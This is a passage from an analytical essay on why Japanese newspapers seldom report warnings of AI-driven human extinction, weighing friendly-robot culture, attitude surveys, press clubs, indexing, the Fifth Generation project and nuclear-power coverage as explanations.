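Politicians have used the argument too. At an Asian Development Bank meeting in May 2016, someone asked Taro Aso, then Japan's finance minister, whether investment in robots would put people out of work. Aso replied that the Japanese had no fear of robots using humans, and credited manga, in which Astro Boy and Doraemon help people in trouble. Ueda and Kimura (2017) report the exchange in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会*, a paper on AI in Japanese comics. They agree with Aso and argue that seeing robots as friends gives Japan an advantage over the United States in developing AI. They also cite a Nikkei survey of children aged 4 to 14, in which a robot came second to a smartphone among the useful devices the children wanted.

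In 2025 the idea appeared in a Japan Times commentary on AI safety. The writer contrasted the "Terminator" school of thought, in which robot overlords kill everyone, with one in which machines are valued colleagues. According to the commentary, a Japanese researcher was arguing that the world's approach to AI safety should aim for that kind of partnership.

### What the explanation requires

Even if all this is right, it is an argument about robots and the people who live with them. To explain what newspapers print, it needs four steps:

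1. Japanese stories and religious ideas present machines as friendlier, or closer to humans, than those of other countries do.
2. People who grow up with them come to like robots more.
3. The liking extends from robots to AI and makes human extinction seem less plausible.
4. Editors feel the same way, or expect their readers to, and so run fewer or shorter stories about existential risk.

### Menacing machines in Japanese fiction

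Tezuka also imagined machines that destroy humanity. In *Phoenix: Future*, a comic he began publishing in 1967, computers govern the last human cities, and two of them start a nuclear war that kills almost everyone. Hayao Miyazaki's comic *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, which began in 1982, takes place long after giant artificial warriors burned down industrial civilisation. Ito's own examples include the 1995 animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, which he remembers for its ecstatic union of humans and machines, but its plot centres on a plan to dissolve all of humanity into a single being.

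As Ito acknowledges, Western fiction also has friendly robots, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. Nobody seems to have counted helpful and dangerous machines in a large sample of Japanese and Western fiction, so the contrast is based on famous characters, for whom it is probably right. In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) also thought that stories of robots taking over the world were less common in Japan. They noted that Japanese comics have villains, but that a good robot may be fighting an evil human or another robot.

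The friendly image is also fairly recent. 孫 traces robots in Japanese popular culture from 1924, when a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.*, a play about a robot uprising, to the debut of Astro Boy in 1951. During the robot craze of around 1931, people admired robots as marvels of science, and in the war years writers for children's magazines portrayed them as weapons. 孫 concludes that the fondness for robots developed as Japan modernised and is not part of the essence of its culture. Animist beliefs are much older, so they cannot explain why the image of robots changed so much in under 30 years.

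New Savanna quotes a commenter on another blog, Astral Codex Ten, who suggested a historical explanation instead. The commenter argued that Westerners imagined robots rebelling before any robots existed. According to the commenter, East Asians first met advanced machines as the weapons of European invaders, and learned to see technology as something to capture and copy. The commenter called this speculation, and the order of events is wrong for robots, because Japanese newspaper readers could learn of *R.U.R.* nearly 60 years before industrial robots became routine news.

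### Do the Japanese like robots more than other people do?

Researchers have been testing this belief for about 20 years. Bartneck and colleagues gave the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people. Most were university students, and the Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands. The scale has 14 statements about using robots, their influence on society and the emotions involved in dealing with them. The Japanese participants were significantly more worried than the others about robots' influence on society (p = .005), although the team had expected them to be especially positive.

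That part of the questionnaire is the most relevant to existential risk. Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022) reproduce the scale in *AI人工物に対する意識と個人の心理的態度の関係*, with five statements under this heading. One is about robots coming to dominate society, and the others are about robots having emotions, robots becoming like living things, dependence on robots, and their effect on children. Bartneck and colleagues published only a combined score, so it is unclear how much the statement about domination contributed.

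The same researchers, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, later surveyed 467 people from seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*. They again found that the Japanese worried about robots' impact on society, and also about the emotional side of dealing with them. Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots. The team suggested that the Japanese see more of robots, in the media and in real life, and so know more about their shortcomings. But some participants came from special-interest groups such as online robot forums, so the results may not represent their countries.

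MacDorman and colleagues drew a better sample, though from an unusual population. They emailed randomly chosen academics at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. About 95% of the Japanese were men, so the fairest comparison is between the men of each country. Both groups preferred people to robots, with the Japanese men averaging −1.76 and the American men −2.23 on a seven-point scale where negative numbers mean a preference for people. The Japanese also felt slightly warmer towards robots and rated them as neither safe nor threatening, while the Americans rated them as slightly threatening.

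People do not always know or admit their own attitudes, so the team added an implicit association test. Participants sort words and pictures as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who links robots with weapons, for example, will be quicker when the two share a key. The test gives a score called D, which is 0 when the person links the attribute equally with robots and humans.

The American and Japanese men both linked pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, and both groups scored −0.40. Both also linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, the Americans (0.23) somewhat more than the Japanese (0.15). MacDorman and colleagues concluded that differences this small hardly amount to "robot mania".

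Later studies have not settled the matter.

| Study | Participants | Attitudes of the Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues, 2005 | 96 Japanese, Dutch and Chinese | more worried about the effect on society |
| Bartneck and colleagues, follow-up | 467 people from seven countries | worried about society and emotions |
| MacDorman and colleagues | 716 Japanese and American academics | slightly more positive in the questionnaire |
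| Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* | 335 Japanese and British | more negative about humanoid robots |
| Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* | Japanese and British, online | less negative about humanoid robots |
| Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* | 669 Japanese and Dutch | more positive in the questionnaire, no different in implicit tests |
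| Kanya (2024), in *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* | Japanese and Austrians | more uncomfortable with the robot shown |

The two comparisons with Britain gave opposite results, although Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn worked on both. A strong national fondness for robots should show up more consistently. Differences in samples, wording and type of robot seem to matter at least as much as nationality.

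### Do animism and fiction affect attitudes?

Koga and colleagues looked for the beliefs that go with a negative view of AI within each country, rather than comparing the average Japanese person with the average Swede. In 2020 they collected usable answers from 1,818 people in Japan and 137 in Sweden. Their sample was far from random, because they contacted an academic society, a university and their own acquaintances, and looked for people interested in AI. Most of the Japanese respondents were young, and two-thirds were men.

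To measure animism, the team asked respondents which things on a list, including a cat, the sea, the wind, their car and AI, have life in them. In Japan, 44% attributed life to natural phenomena or manufactured objects, compared with 26% in Sweden. If animism made people comfortable with AI, the more animist respondents should have had fewer negative attitudes.

The table shows how strongly several beliefs correlated with negative attitudes toward AI in the Japanese sample. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare how people rank on two measures and range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A positive figure means that people who scored higher on the belief tended to be more negative about AI.

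| Belief or experience | Using AI now | AI with emotions or life | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| AI has a positive image in popular culture | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Number of Japanese AI films seen | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Fear of losing work to AI | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Wanting AI to be humanlike | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.40 |

Animism was almost unrelated to attitudes toward AI. The more animist respondents were very slightly more negative about using AI and very slightly more open to a relationship with it. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's rankings. The correlation with animism was practically zero in the middle column, which is the closest to existential risk because it covers fears about an imagined future AI. The popular-culture results were just as weak. Fear for one's job mattered much more, contrary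 to what Aso told the bankers. Koga and colleagues concluded that the Japanese and the Swedes were more alike than different.

These results do not rule out a cultural effect. If nearly everyone in Japan grew up with Doraemon, comparing Japanese people with one another cannot show an effect they all share. The film figures are also weak evidence, since respondents had seen on average only 0.3 of the three Japanese works on the list. They had seen few of the Western ones either, 0.9 out of 13 compared with 3.2 in Sweden. That fits the idea that Japanese people have less exposure to Hollywood's killer machines, though the respondents' age may also explain it.

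### Pessimism about AI

The cultural argument also depends on feelings about robots carrying over to AI. Astro Boy is a character with a face and a conscience, whereas the warnings of September 2026 concern software running in data centres. Kawashima found that newspapers in the 1960s did not connect Astro Boy with artificial intelligence.

If the affection carried over to AI, the Japanese should be optimistic about it, but Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) brings together evidence that they are not. The main source is a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University used in its *AI Index Report 2025*. The survey covered more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society in the next three to five years, although they were slightly less pessimistic than in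 2022. An OECD report from December 2025 also described much more scepticism about generative AI in Japan than in other Asian countries.

The comparison with the rest of Asia is a problem for the religious argument. China and South Korea share much of Japan's Buddhist and Confucian heritage, but the Chinese were far more optimistic about AI than the Japanese, and the South Koreans were too on some questions. Shinto is the only tradition in the argument specific to Japan, and its animism should have made the Japanese more comfortable with AI than their neighbours.

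The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests three causes unrelated to robots in fiction. Many Japanese expect a bleak economic future, so they see new technology as a threat to their jobs. They also have little trust in the government and companies promoting AI, and few of them use it. About 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, according to the OECD, compared with 30% to 55% in other countries with similar data. When the communications ministry asked people why they did not use generative AI, about 40% said they had no need for it, and a slightly larger share said they did not know how to use it.

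None of this amounts to a fear of extinction. The foundation lists worries about jobs, privacy, unreliable answers, copyright, deepfakes and children's ability to think, but not about human extinction or a permanent loss of control. That does not prove that few Japanese people believe in these risks, because pollsters only learn about the worries they ask about. The surveys also all predate the warnings of September 2026.

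Low expectations of AI may make extinction harder to believe in. A person has to think AI will become extremely capable before worrying that it could overpower humanity, and someone who sees no use for it in daily life may find such capability far-fetched. This is a guess, but it would explain how people in a country can be gloomy about AI without much fear of a takeover.

The Japanese answers resembled those from several Western countries. If Japan is about as pessimistic as the West but its newspapers write much less about extinction, the public's general attitude to AI does not explain the difference well.

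### Who tells the friendly-robot story?

Some scholars think the idea of a special Japanese bond with robots deserves as much study as the attitudes it describes. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that the Japanese government and robot makers promoted household robots as part of a national vision of the future. *Innovation 25*, a government strategy from 2007, described the daily life of an imaginary family in 2025 that owns a household robot. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, who study makers of emotional robots, also think government and industry have encouraged the idea of a special bond.

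Aso's reply in 2016 fits this criticism, because the claim that manga had cured the Japanese of their fear of robots was useful for defending his investment policy. The criticism weakens the idea that ancient beliefs produced the affection for robots, though the affection may still be real, since publicity can change attitudes. If officials and companies spread the story because they wanted to sell robots, the culture may be partly a result of economic interests, which are also a rival explanation for the scarcity.

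Foreigners have also helped to spread the idea that Japan has a friendly-robot culture. MacDorman and colleagues took their hypotheses from the Western news stereotype of a robot-mad Japan, and suspected that it reflected Western journalists more than the Japanese. *Artificial Intelligence/Robots and Social Impacts* (2019), a paper in a Japanese information systems journal, calls for an end to "techno-orientalism", the habit of treating Japan as an exotic, high-tech opposite of the West. Tezuka made his remarks about mountains and rivers in reply to foreign reporters who had already decided that Japan was different.

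Many Japanese people themselves repeat the story that Japan loves robots. MacDorman and colleagues noted that, in earlier interviews, many Japanese robot researchers had mentioned Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none had admitted to being an animist. People who are unsure of their own feelings may fall back on a popular explanation. Someone who says that Japan loves robots may still feel uneasy when a machine turns their grandmother over in a hospital bed.

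That could be why the Japanese participants in the study by Diana and colleagues were more positive than the Dutch in the questionnaire but not in the implicit tests. The implicit tests are an imperfect measure of people's beliefs too, because they also pick up associations that people have absorbed from films or the news but don't agree with.

### From readers to editors

The last step, from public attitudes to editors' choices, has the least evidence. No researcher seems to have asked Japanese editors whether they find existential risk plausible or expect readers to laugh at it.

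Published coverage does not suggest a cultural taboo. In September 2026, editors at TBS, Akahata and Newsweek Japan all put "human extinction" in headlines, and the Yomiuri has warned its readers about AI for years. These editors did not seem to worry that an audience raised on Doraemon would reject a frightening story.

The upbeat tone of much of the AI coverage may simply reflect how Japanese newspapers cover new science. Takeda and colleagues found that they most often presented regenerative medicine and brain science as useful tools too. Stem cells have no popular character like Astro Boy, so the press probably did not need one to be positive about AI.

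### Culture and the choice of fears

Supporters of the cultural explanation can reply that culture may affect only which dangers seem realistic, without making people optimistic about AI. Someone in Osaka could dislike AI, expect to lose a job to it and want strict laws, and still regard a machine uprising as fiction. If so, evidence of pessimism about AI would not count against the cultural explanation.

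A few findings support this version. Syrdal and colleagues found the British less negative about humanoid robots overall, but unwilling to have them do anything that requires empathy, care or independent decisions. The British seem to have wanted to keep humans and machines distinct, as Kaplan's argument would predict. The Japanese academics also linked robots with weapons less strongly, although the difference was small.

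The 2024 warning from the Yomiuri and NTT may be another example, because in it people cause the catastrophe and the AI has no goals of its own. Ueda and Kimura, who believe in the friendly-robot tradition, name human extinction as the greatest danger people associate with AI, but they object that talk of a threat to humanity confuses today's specialised systems with a future general one.

Other findings count against this explanation. In the 2005 survey by Bartneck and colleagues, Japanese respondents were more worried than Dutch and Chinese respondents on the set of questions that includes robots dominating society. In 2017, Shimada was already describing a public stir over "AI threat" arguments.

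The narrower version is also hard to test, because it can fit almost any result. If Japanese people are optimistic about AI, the optimism can be attributed to culture, and if they are worried, culture can still be used to explain why they worry about jobs and fraud rather than extinction. To test it fairly, researchers would have to ask people in Japan and elsewhere how likely they think each danger is, including extinction, and compare people who expect equally capable AI. Even a clear difference would only show what readers believe. An editor who thinks extinction is possible may still leave it out because no official has mentioned it at a briefing.

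## Do press clubs and newsroom routines explain the scarcity?

Press clubs probably help keep existential risk out of reports on Japanese AI policy, because club reporters write mostly about what officials tell them, and officials seldom mention it. The clubs have far less influence on coverage of warnings from abroad, which reach newsrooms by other routes. The best-known accounts of the clubs concern politics and scandals rather than AI, so the link to AI coverage is an inference. Kuga notes in *An impregnable fortress of information* that very few studies of the clubs exist on any subject.

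### From one briefing to many similar stories

In 1990 the Asahi let Laurie Freeman, an American political scientist, watch the press clubs at parliament, the prime minister's office and the headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Her paper *Japan's Press Clubs as Information Cartels* describes a closed shop in which a small group of news organisations controls access to official sources and punishes members who break its rules. She later developed the argument in the book *Closing the Shop* (2000).

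Estimates of the number of press clubs ranged from 400 to 1,000 when Freeman was writing. Members normally had to work for a company in the newspaper publishers' association. Only about 17 organisations were regular members of the main Tokyo clubs: the five national newspapers, four regional ones, the agencies Kyodo and Jiji, and six broadcasters. The 1984 rules of the club at the prime minister's office excluded reporters from magazines, trade papers and party newspapers.

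Suppose the economy ministry is about to announce a subsidy for Japanese AI models. (The announcement is invented, but the routine largely follows Freeman's account.) Officials give every member of the ministry's press club the same document in advance, under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Reporters get a few hours to understand a complicated scheme, and their stories all come out at the same time. After the press conference, an official may hold a *kondan*, an informal briefing. The reporters can quote some of what they hear there but cannot name the speaker. They all return to their desks with the same facts and the same explanation of why the subsidy matters.

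Press club reporters read one another's newspapers the next morning to see what they missed. Japanese journalists use the word *tokuochi* for the embarrassment of being the only one without a story that every rival has. An editor will complain if a reporter leaves out the size of a subsidy, but not if the reporter didn't ask whether more powerful models might escape human control, because nobody else asked either.

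Daily contact also makes reporters reluctant to annoy their sources. Young political reporters would arrive at a faction leader's house at about 7:30 in the morning and follow the politician for most of the day. Freeman cites a ranking of reporters by how far they got into the house. The lowest-ranked drank coffee in a small room by the entrance, the next had sake in the living room, and those above them could help themselves to the Rémy Martin in the study. The most trusted could nap in the politician's bedroom. A civil servant in charge of AI policy presumably gets less of this attention.

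Freeman also saw what happened to a newspaper that broke the rules. In May 1990, shortly before a visit by South Korea's president, reporters were trying to find out the wording of the emperor's expected apology for colonial rule. On 15 May every major newspaper quoted the same politician on its front page, asking whether Japan really had to grovel any further. They identified him only as "one of the heads" of the LDP, which could have meant any of three men. The next evening the Asahi named him as Ichiro Ozawa, the party's secretary general, who had already apologised to the South Korean ambassador over the affair.

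The other club members were furious and called a meeting. They heard from the Asahi's reporters, sent them out of the room and decided to demand a written apology to the club, a personal apology to Ozawa and no further use of his name in connection with the remark. They threatened to bar the Asahi from covering parliament if anything similar happened again. The Asahi complied. Within weeks the reporter who covered Ozawa had moved to the labour ministry's club, a transfer the newspaper said it had already planned. In Freeman's account, the rival newspapers rather than Ozawa imposed the penalties.

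Japanese critics call this kind of reporting *happyō* journalism, or "announcement journalism". In *新聞の自己検証報道の意義*, a paper on how newspapers examine their own conduct, Matsuura (1995) treats uniform stories and mutual constraint among reporters as the basic structure of *happyō* journalism.

### The dispute over the clubs

Nihon Shinbun Kyokai, the publishers' association, sees the clubs as a way to get information from reluctant officials. Its *Kisha Club Guidelines* (2002, revised 2006) trace them to 1890, when journalists banded together to demand entry to the new parliament. The association argues that a ministry with its own website and press conferences can choose to publish only what flatters it, but reporters who work in the building and organise the conferences themselves can press for the rest. It also credits the clubs with news blackouts that protect kidnap victims.

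In the guidelines, the association acknowledges criticism that the clubs are closed, elitist and inclined to act in unison, though it attributes some of this criticism to misunderstanding. It tells clubs to admit foreign and other outside media of similar standing, to use embargoes sparingly and never to restrict what individual reporters do. These rules don't prove that clubs behave this way. The guidelines also keep a disciplinary procedure much like the one Freeman witnessed, in which a committee of senior editors from the member companies hears the accused and decides what to do by a two-thirds majority.

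The history of the clubs is also less heroic than the association suggests. According to Mori's *戦時期の記者倶楽部再編*, the early clubs varied, some ministries had several, and magazines and small newspapers could belong. The clubs at the central ministries all closed on 9 December 1941, the day after Japan went to war with the United States. A newspaper league, in consultation with the government, replaced them with a single body at each ministry, and official announcements went through it.

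Reporters Without Borders, which ranks 180 countries for press freedom, regularly criticises the clubs. Japan Today's *Japan ranks worst among G7 in 2025 world press freedom rankings* (2025) reported the organisation's complaint that they reserve news conferences and access to senior officials for the main news organisations, which encourages self-censorship and discriminates against foreign journalists. The Japan Times quoted its view that government and corporate pressure leads to "heavy self-censorship" on sensitive topics such as corruption and sexual harassment. State Media Monitor, a website that studies government influence on the media, says the clubs still shape what gets reported and by whom.

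Japan's press freedom ranking is weak evidence about its AI coverage. Japan ranked 62nd in 2026, two places above the United States, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Ranks 62nd in Press Freedom* (2026). Yet the American press has given much more space to warnings of extinction from AI. Japan also ranked near the top ten in 2010 and then fell sharply, although it had press clubs throughout.

Access to press conferences has improved since Freeman's fieldwork. A communications ministry survey of March 2010 listed the conferences where freelancers and internet reporters could attend and ask questions, including those of the Cabinet Office and the communications, economy and education ministries. These bodies now handle most AI policy between them, so an outsider could have asked them about existential risk. But the survey covered only press conferences, and much of the influence Freeman described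 comes from informal briefings and visits to officials' homes.

That closeness still causes scandals. Tsukamoto, in *日本新聞協会「記者クラブに関する見解」小史*, writes that the head of the Tokyo High Public Prosecutors Office resigned in 2020 after admitting that he had played mahjong for money during the Covid emergency. The other players were two Sankei reporters and an Asahi employee who used to be a reporter. But good contacts can also produce hostile stories. In 2017 a former top civil servant at the education ministry told the Asahi that his own staff had shown him documents mentioning "the prime minister's wishes" in connection with a veterinary school run by a friend of Shinzo Abe.

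Self-censorship probably doesn't explain the silence on existential risk. *False Dawn* (2016), an article on the decline of watchdog journalism in Japan, argues that the system encourages journalists to collude with official sources, and lists subjects that mainstream reporters avoid, including the imperial family, war crimes, corporate wrongdoing and the death penalty. A critical story on any of those subjects would offend somebody powerful in Japan, but a story about American companies building a technology they cannot control would offend hardly anyone there. If the clubs keep such stories out of the news, they do so by filling reporters' days with other work.

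### Which clubs and desks hear about AI

No single press club covers AI. The table shows where the main kinds of AI news are likely to enter a national newspaper. These entry points are inferred from the responsibilities of ministries and news desks, and arrangements differ between newspapers.

| AI news | Usual origin | Press club | Likely desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Cabinet and Cabinet Office | prime minister's office, Cabinet Office | political |
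| Subsidies and business guidelines | economy and communications ministries | one at each ministry | economic |
| Fraud and faked images | police | police headquarters | social affairs |
| Japanese companies | press releases, business federation Keidanren | Keidanren and NTT; most companies have none | economic |
| Research | universities, education ministry | education ministry, some universities | science |
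| Warnings from American developers | social media posts, foreign news agencies | none | international |

Reporters usually belong to one club and cover only what arises there. In Freeman's day they often could not attend another club's conferences, even when colleagues from their own newspaper were members. She found that reporters could feel closer to competitors in their own club than to colleagues on a rival desk. Political and social affairs reporters were particularly hostile to each other. Under this system, a subsidy, a fraud or a research result clearly belongs to a particular club or desk, but the claim that AI might end human control over the future does not. The political reporter covers the cabinet, the economic reporter covers chips, and the international editor is busy covering a war.

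Several of the Japanese outlets known to have carried extinction warnings in September 2026, such as Akahata, Newsweek Japan and J-CAST, are outside the traditional clubs. This fits an old pattern, since Freeman pointed out that magazines, which the clubs excluded, had broken many of Japan's big political scandals. But TBS and TV Asahi, which are regular members of the main clubs, also carried the warnings. Free websites are easier to find than newspaper pages behind a paywall, which may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

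### Indexing

A reporter can depend on officials without belonging to a press club. The American political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that journalists "index" the range of opinions in the news to the range they hear among officials and other powerful people. On his account, the news contains both views of a war when the government and the opposition disagree, but gives little space to critics outside parliament, however many there are, when the two agree. His example was the *New York Times* in the 1980s, whose coverage of American support for rebels in Nicaragua became less critical when opposition in Congress faded.

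If indexing applies to AI, Japanese coverage would focus on growth, copyright, fraud and regulation, because politicians, ministries and business federations argue about those. Existential risk would appear when someone with power raised it and disappear afterwards. This could happen even if reporters disagreed with the government, as long as they took their list of questions from the people they cover.

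Judging by Britain, what officials say seems to matter more than how closed their briefings are. Freeman thought the British had a milder form of the closed shop, and political reporters there still attend group briefings as members of "the lobby". Yet extinction warnings became prominent in the British press in 2023, the year Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke publicly about the danger and invited other governments to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

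Japan signed the summit's declaration, which mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Japanese reporters could therefore cite a document their own government had approved when writing about catastrophic risk. If news coverage follows official statements, as indexing predicts, their reports that week should have mentioned catastrophe more often than usual, but it is unknown how many did.

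Newspapers also criticise AI policy without waiting for officials to do so. The Yomiuri has done this in editorials, and the publishers' association did it in a statement on generative AI on 17 May 2023, two days before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. The association complained that law and social institutions were not keeping up with the technology, that developers disclosed too little and that confusion in public debate could unsettle society. Katsu Tsunoda, the Asahi's chief executive, went further in his slides for a university conference in March 2025. He wrote that AI might equal or exceed human intelligence and so become a new "power", the word Japanese journalists use for the state, and that the news media should monitor it with the help of experts.

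This rules out simple deference as an explanation, at least in editorials and public statements. Editorial writers work at head office and don't depend on a ministry's goodwill for their next story, so they can be bolder than the reporters in the clubs. But even the bold statements stay close to the official list of subjects. The association wrote about false information and personal data. Tsunoda had just raised the possibility of machines more intelligent than people, but the specific danger in his slides was disinformation made more convincing by AI.

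### The Fifth Generation Computer

The Japanese press had once before covered a machine that was supposed to think like a human being. In the early 1980s the trade ministry, now the economy ministry, launched the Fifth Generation Computer project to show that Japan could develop original technology. The four earlier generations of computers had differed in their components, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced transistors, but the fifth was supposed to differ in how it worked.

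An ordinary computer carries out instructions mostly one after another. The new machine would start from facts and rules written in formal logic and work out what followed from them. If told that every whale is a mammal and that a certain animal is a whale, it would infer that the animal is a mammal. Real problems require a huge number of these steps, so the designers wanted hardware that could perform many of them at once. That was the goal of Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project and its research institute, ICOT, which opened in 1982.

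The ministry and the media described the project to the public in much grander terms, as a computer with eyes, ears and a mouth that would think like a person. Hisayoshi Kabata studied the news coverage in a 2017 paper, which Kawashima summarises. Kabata found that the ministry exaggerated to win its budget, and that the press uncritically accepted what the bureaucrats said. Journalists also wanted to explain the project in terms readers would understand, and a talking machine is easier to picture than parallel inference.

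日本情報処理開発協会's *第5世代のコンピュータ* (1982), an official publication, summarises a computing foundation's study for the project, funded partly by proceeds from bicycle racing. It opens with society rather than logic. The foundation wrote that computers had come to act as society's central nervous system, and that the standardised, centralised way of life that had prevailed since the first industrial revolution was about to change profoundly.

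The project ended after ten years. *제5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992), a South Korean assessment, reports that the Japanese government closed it at an international conference in June 1992 and promised to make all its results public. A committee had met the month before to set up the next ten-year computing programme. The magazine of Japan's information processing society later published an article about what the researchers had been doing, titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* (1996).

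In the 1980s, a ministry looking for money promoted the idea of a machine that could think as well as a person, and the newspapers seem to have treated it as a national ambition. Many arguments for existential risk start from the same idea, so the case shows how official framing can affect the way newspapers present it. A ministry that wants funds for AI today has the same reason to describe the benefits generously and leave out the possibility of a catastrophe for everyone.

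The Fifth Generation coverage is weaker evidence about the press clubs themselves. In the summary, Kawashima attributes the exaggeration to reliance on officials but does not say whether reporters got their information through a press club. The excitement also extended beyond Japan. Britain and the United States started rival research programmes, and Americans could read inflated accounts of the project even though no press clubs were involved. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan might take the lead in computing.

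### Job rotation, smaller newsrooms and foreign news

Reporters in the clubs move on after two or three years, usually to a different ministry or organisation. A journalist who moves from the police beat to the economy ministry has to learn who the officials are, then what a language model is, and may be reassigned before they can judge whether a safety test is meaningful. Rotation makes reporters depend more on officials who explain things patiently, and it favours stories that need no background knowledge. Science desks may keep reporters longer, but there seems to be no count of Japanese journalists who specialise in AI.

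The number of newspaper journalists also fell by 26%, from 20,979 in 2004 to 15,434 in 2024, according to publishers' association figures in the slides from Tsunoda's talk. Tsunoda presented the decline as a reason to use AI in the newsroom. Having fewer reporters must also make it harder to take someone off daily coverage for a month to investigate a speculative danger.

But staffing cannot explain why Japan differs from other countries. American newspapers lost more than half their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, and still reported extinction warnings prominently. The shortage of reporters also didn't stop Japanese newspapers from writing far more about AI in general after 2014.

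Newspapers get foreign news differently from press-club news. A national newspaper has its own correspondents in the United States but also receives a constant supply of wire copy, and the editor on duty in Tokyo decides what to use. This routine ought to bring existential risk into Japanese newspapers. Reuters and AFP both carried the warnings of 2026, so an editor who wanted a story only had to translate and shorten it. But shortening may remove the reasons behind the warnings. Agencies put the latest event at the top and the explanation further down, and an editor with room for 300 words will cut from the bottom. Readers then learn that a researcher has resigned and that he fears for humanity, but not why.

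The routine also affects the next day's follow-up coverage. After a domestic announcement, reporters can question a ministry or ask an opposition party for a reaction. The Tokyo newsroom has nothing to follow up on a statement from California unless somebody decides that the story has a Japanese side. That could explain why the coverage of September 2026, though easy to find, quoted so few Japanese people.

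### When newspapers took up nuclear danger

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the institutions were much the same. The ministry that promoted the Fifth Generation Computer also backed nuclear power, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had its own press club. If press clubs generally kept catastrophic risks out of the news, coverage of nuclear disaster should have been scarce too.

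In *朝日新聞と読売新聞の社説における原発報道の論調とフレーム*, published by Waseda University, Nawa and Nakamura examined how Japan's two largest newspapers, the Asahi and the Yomiuri, responded to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. They collected 1,000 editorials that mentioned nuclear power stations, from the day of the earthquake to the end of 2013, took every second one, and recorded whether it was for or against keeping nuclear power. Nawa worked for Toshiba's energy business, which builds nuclear plants, but this method leaves limited room for bias.

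| Position on keeping nuclear power | Asahi (285 editorials) | Yomiuri (215 editorials) |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 98 (34%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| In favour | 2 (1%) | 92 (43%) |
| Mixed | 5 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| No position | 180 (63%) | 118 (55%) |

Four students independently recoded 84 of the editorials. Agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.66), but the difference between the newspapers is far too large for coding errors to explain.

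In a computer analysis of the editorials' vocabulary, the Yomiuri was about twice as likely as the Asahi to discuss energy policy and the economy (39% of editorials compared with 19%), while the Asahi wrote more about evacuation. More than half of the Yomiuri's editorials in favour of nuclear power used the economic frame. The two newspapers reached opposite conclusions although their reporters attended the same briefings, and the argument about growth prevailed in the Yomiuri.

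Neither newspaper simply followed the government. In 2012 the cabinet of the Democratic Party of Japan adopted a goal of ending nuclear power by the 2030s, but the Yomiuri supported nuclear power in 54% of its editorials that year. The LDP returned to office in December and wanted to restart reactors, but in 2013 the Asahi opposed nuclear power in 46% of its editorials, slightly more than the year before. This result fits indexing better than deference, because a major party shared each newspaper's position at some point.

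The news coverage in the first weeks got a worse reputation than the editorials. Critics accused the big newspapers and broadcasters of relaying reassurances from the company and the government, and freelancers complained of restricted access. But the Mainichi and the Tokyo Shimbun later published critical reporting on what officials had left unsaid. The Asahi had already warned in an editorial on 13 March 2011, two days after the earthquake, that the reactor core might be melting, and called on the government to prepare for the worst. A spokesman for the nuclear regulator had said at a press conference the day before that a meltdown was possible.

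The Asahi was using catastrophic language about nuclear power long before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Nawa and Nakamura describe an earlier study by Nanaho Oyama, who classified the newspaper's editorials on nuclear power from 1945 to 1998. In the early decades the main frame was progress. From the 1970s that frame declined and two others replaced it. One was "Runaway", in which nuclear power is dangerous, unfinished or beyond anyone's control, and the other was about evasive and irresponsible organisations. This change began before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Nawa and Nakamura point out that Oyama did not report whether a second coder would have classified the editorials the same way.

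Japanese newspapers can therefore spend decades describing a technology as something that might escape control while their reporters work from the press clubs of the ministry that promotes it. By the 1970s, though, reporters could cover the nuclear danger as a domestic story. Residents were suing to stop a reactor at Ikata in Shikoku, and the Socialist Party, then the largest opposition party, had turned against nuclear power. In 1974 the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* leaked radiation on its first test voyage, and angry fishermen kept it from returning to port for weeks. Reporters who wanted to question the official account could call plaintiffs, members of parliament or fishing cooperatives in Japan who were willing to talk.

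## Does the lack of AI risk advocates explain the scarcity?

A shortage of advocates helps to explain why Japanese news reports on existential risk quote so few Japanese people, but it is a weaker explanation for why there are so few reports. Japan has researchers who discuss the danger openly, and several small groups have worked on it since 2023, but hardly anyone has a paid job explaining it to the public. The best-known of these researchers also talk more about how people could live with superintelligent AI than about the risk that it could kill them.

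### What advocates give reporters

If Reuters sends a Tokyo newspaper a story about an American scientist who fears that AI will end humanity, the editor can print it without following it up. To write a Japanese story the next day, a reporter needs someone in Japan who can judge the warning and explain it in Japanese before the deadline. An event, such as a press conference or a parliamentary hearing, gives the newspaper a reason to run the story that day. A document, such as an open letter or a report, lets the reporter attribute an alarming claim to someone else.

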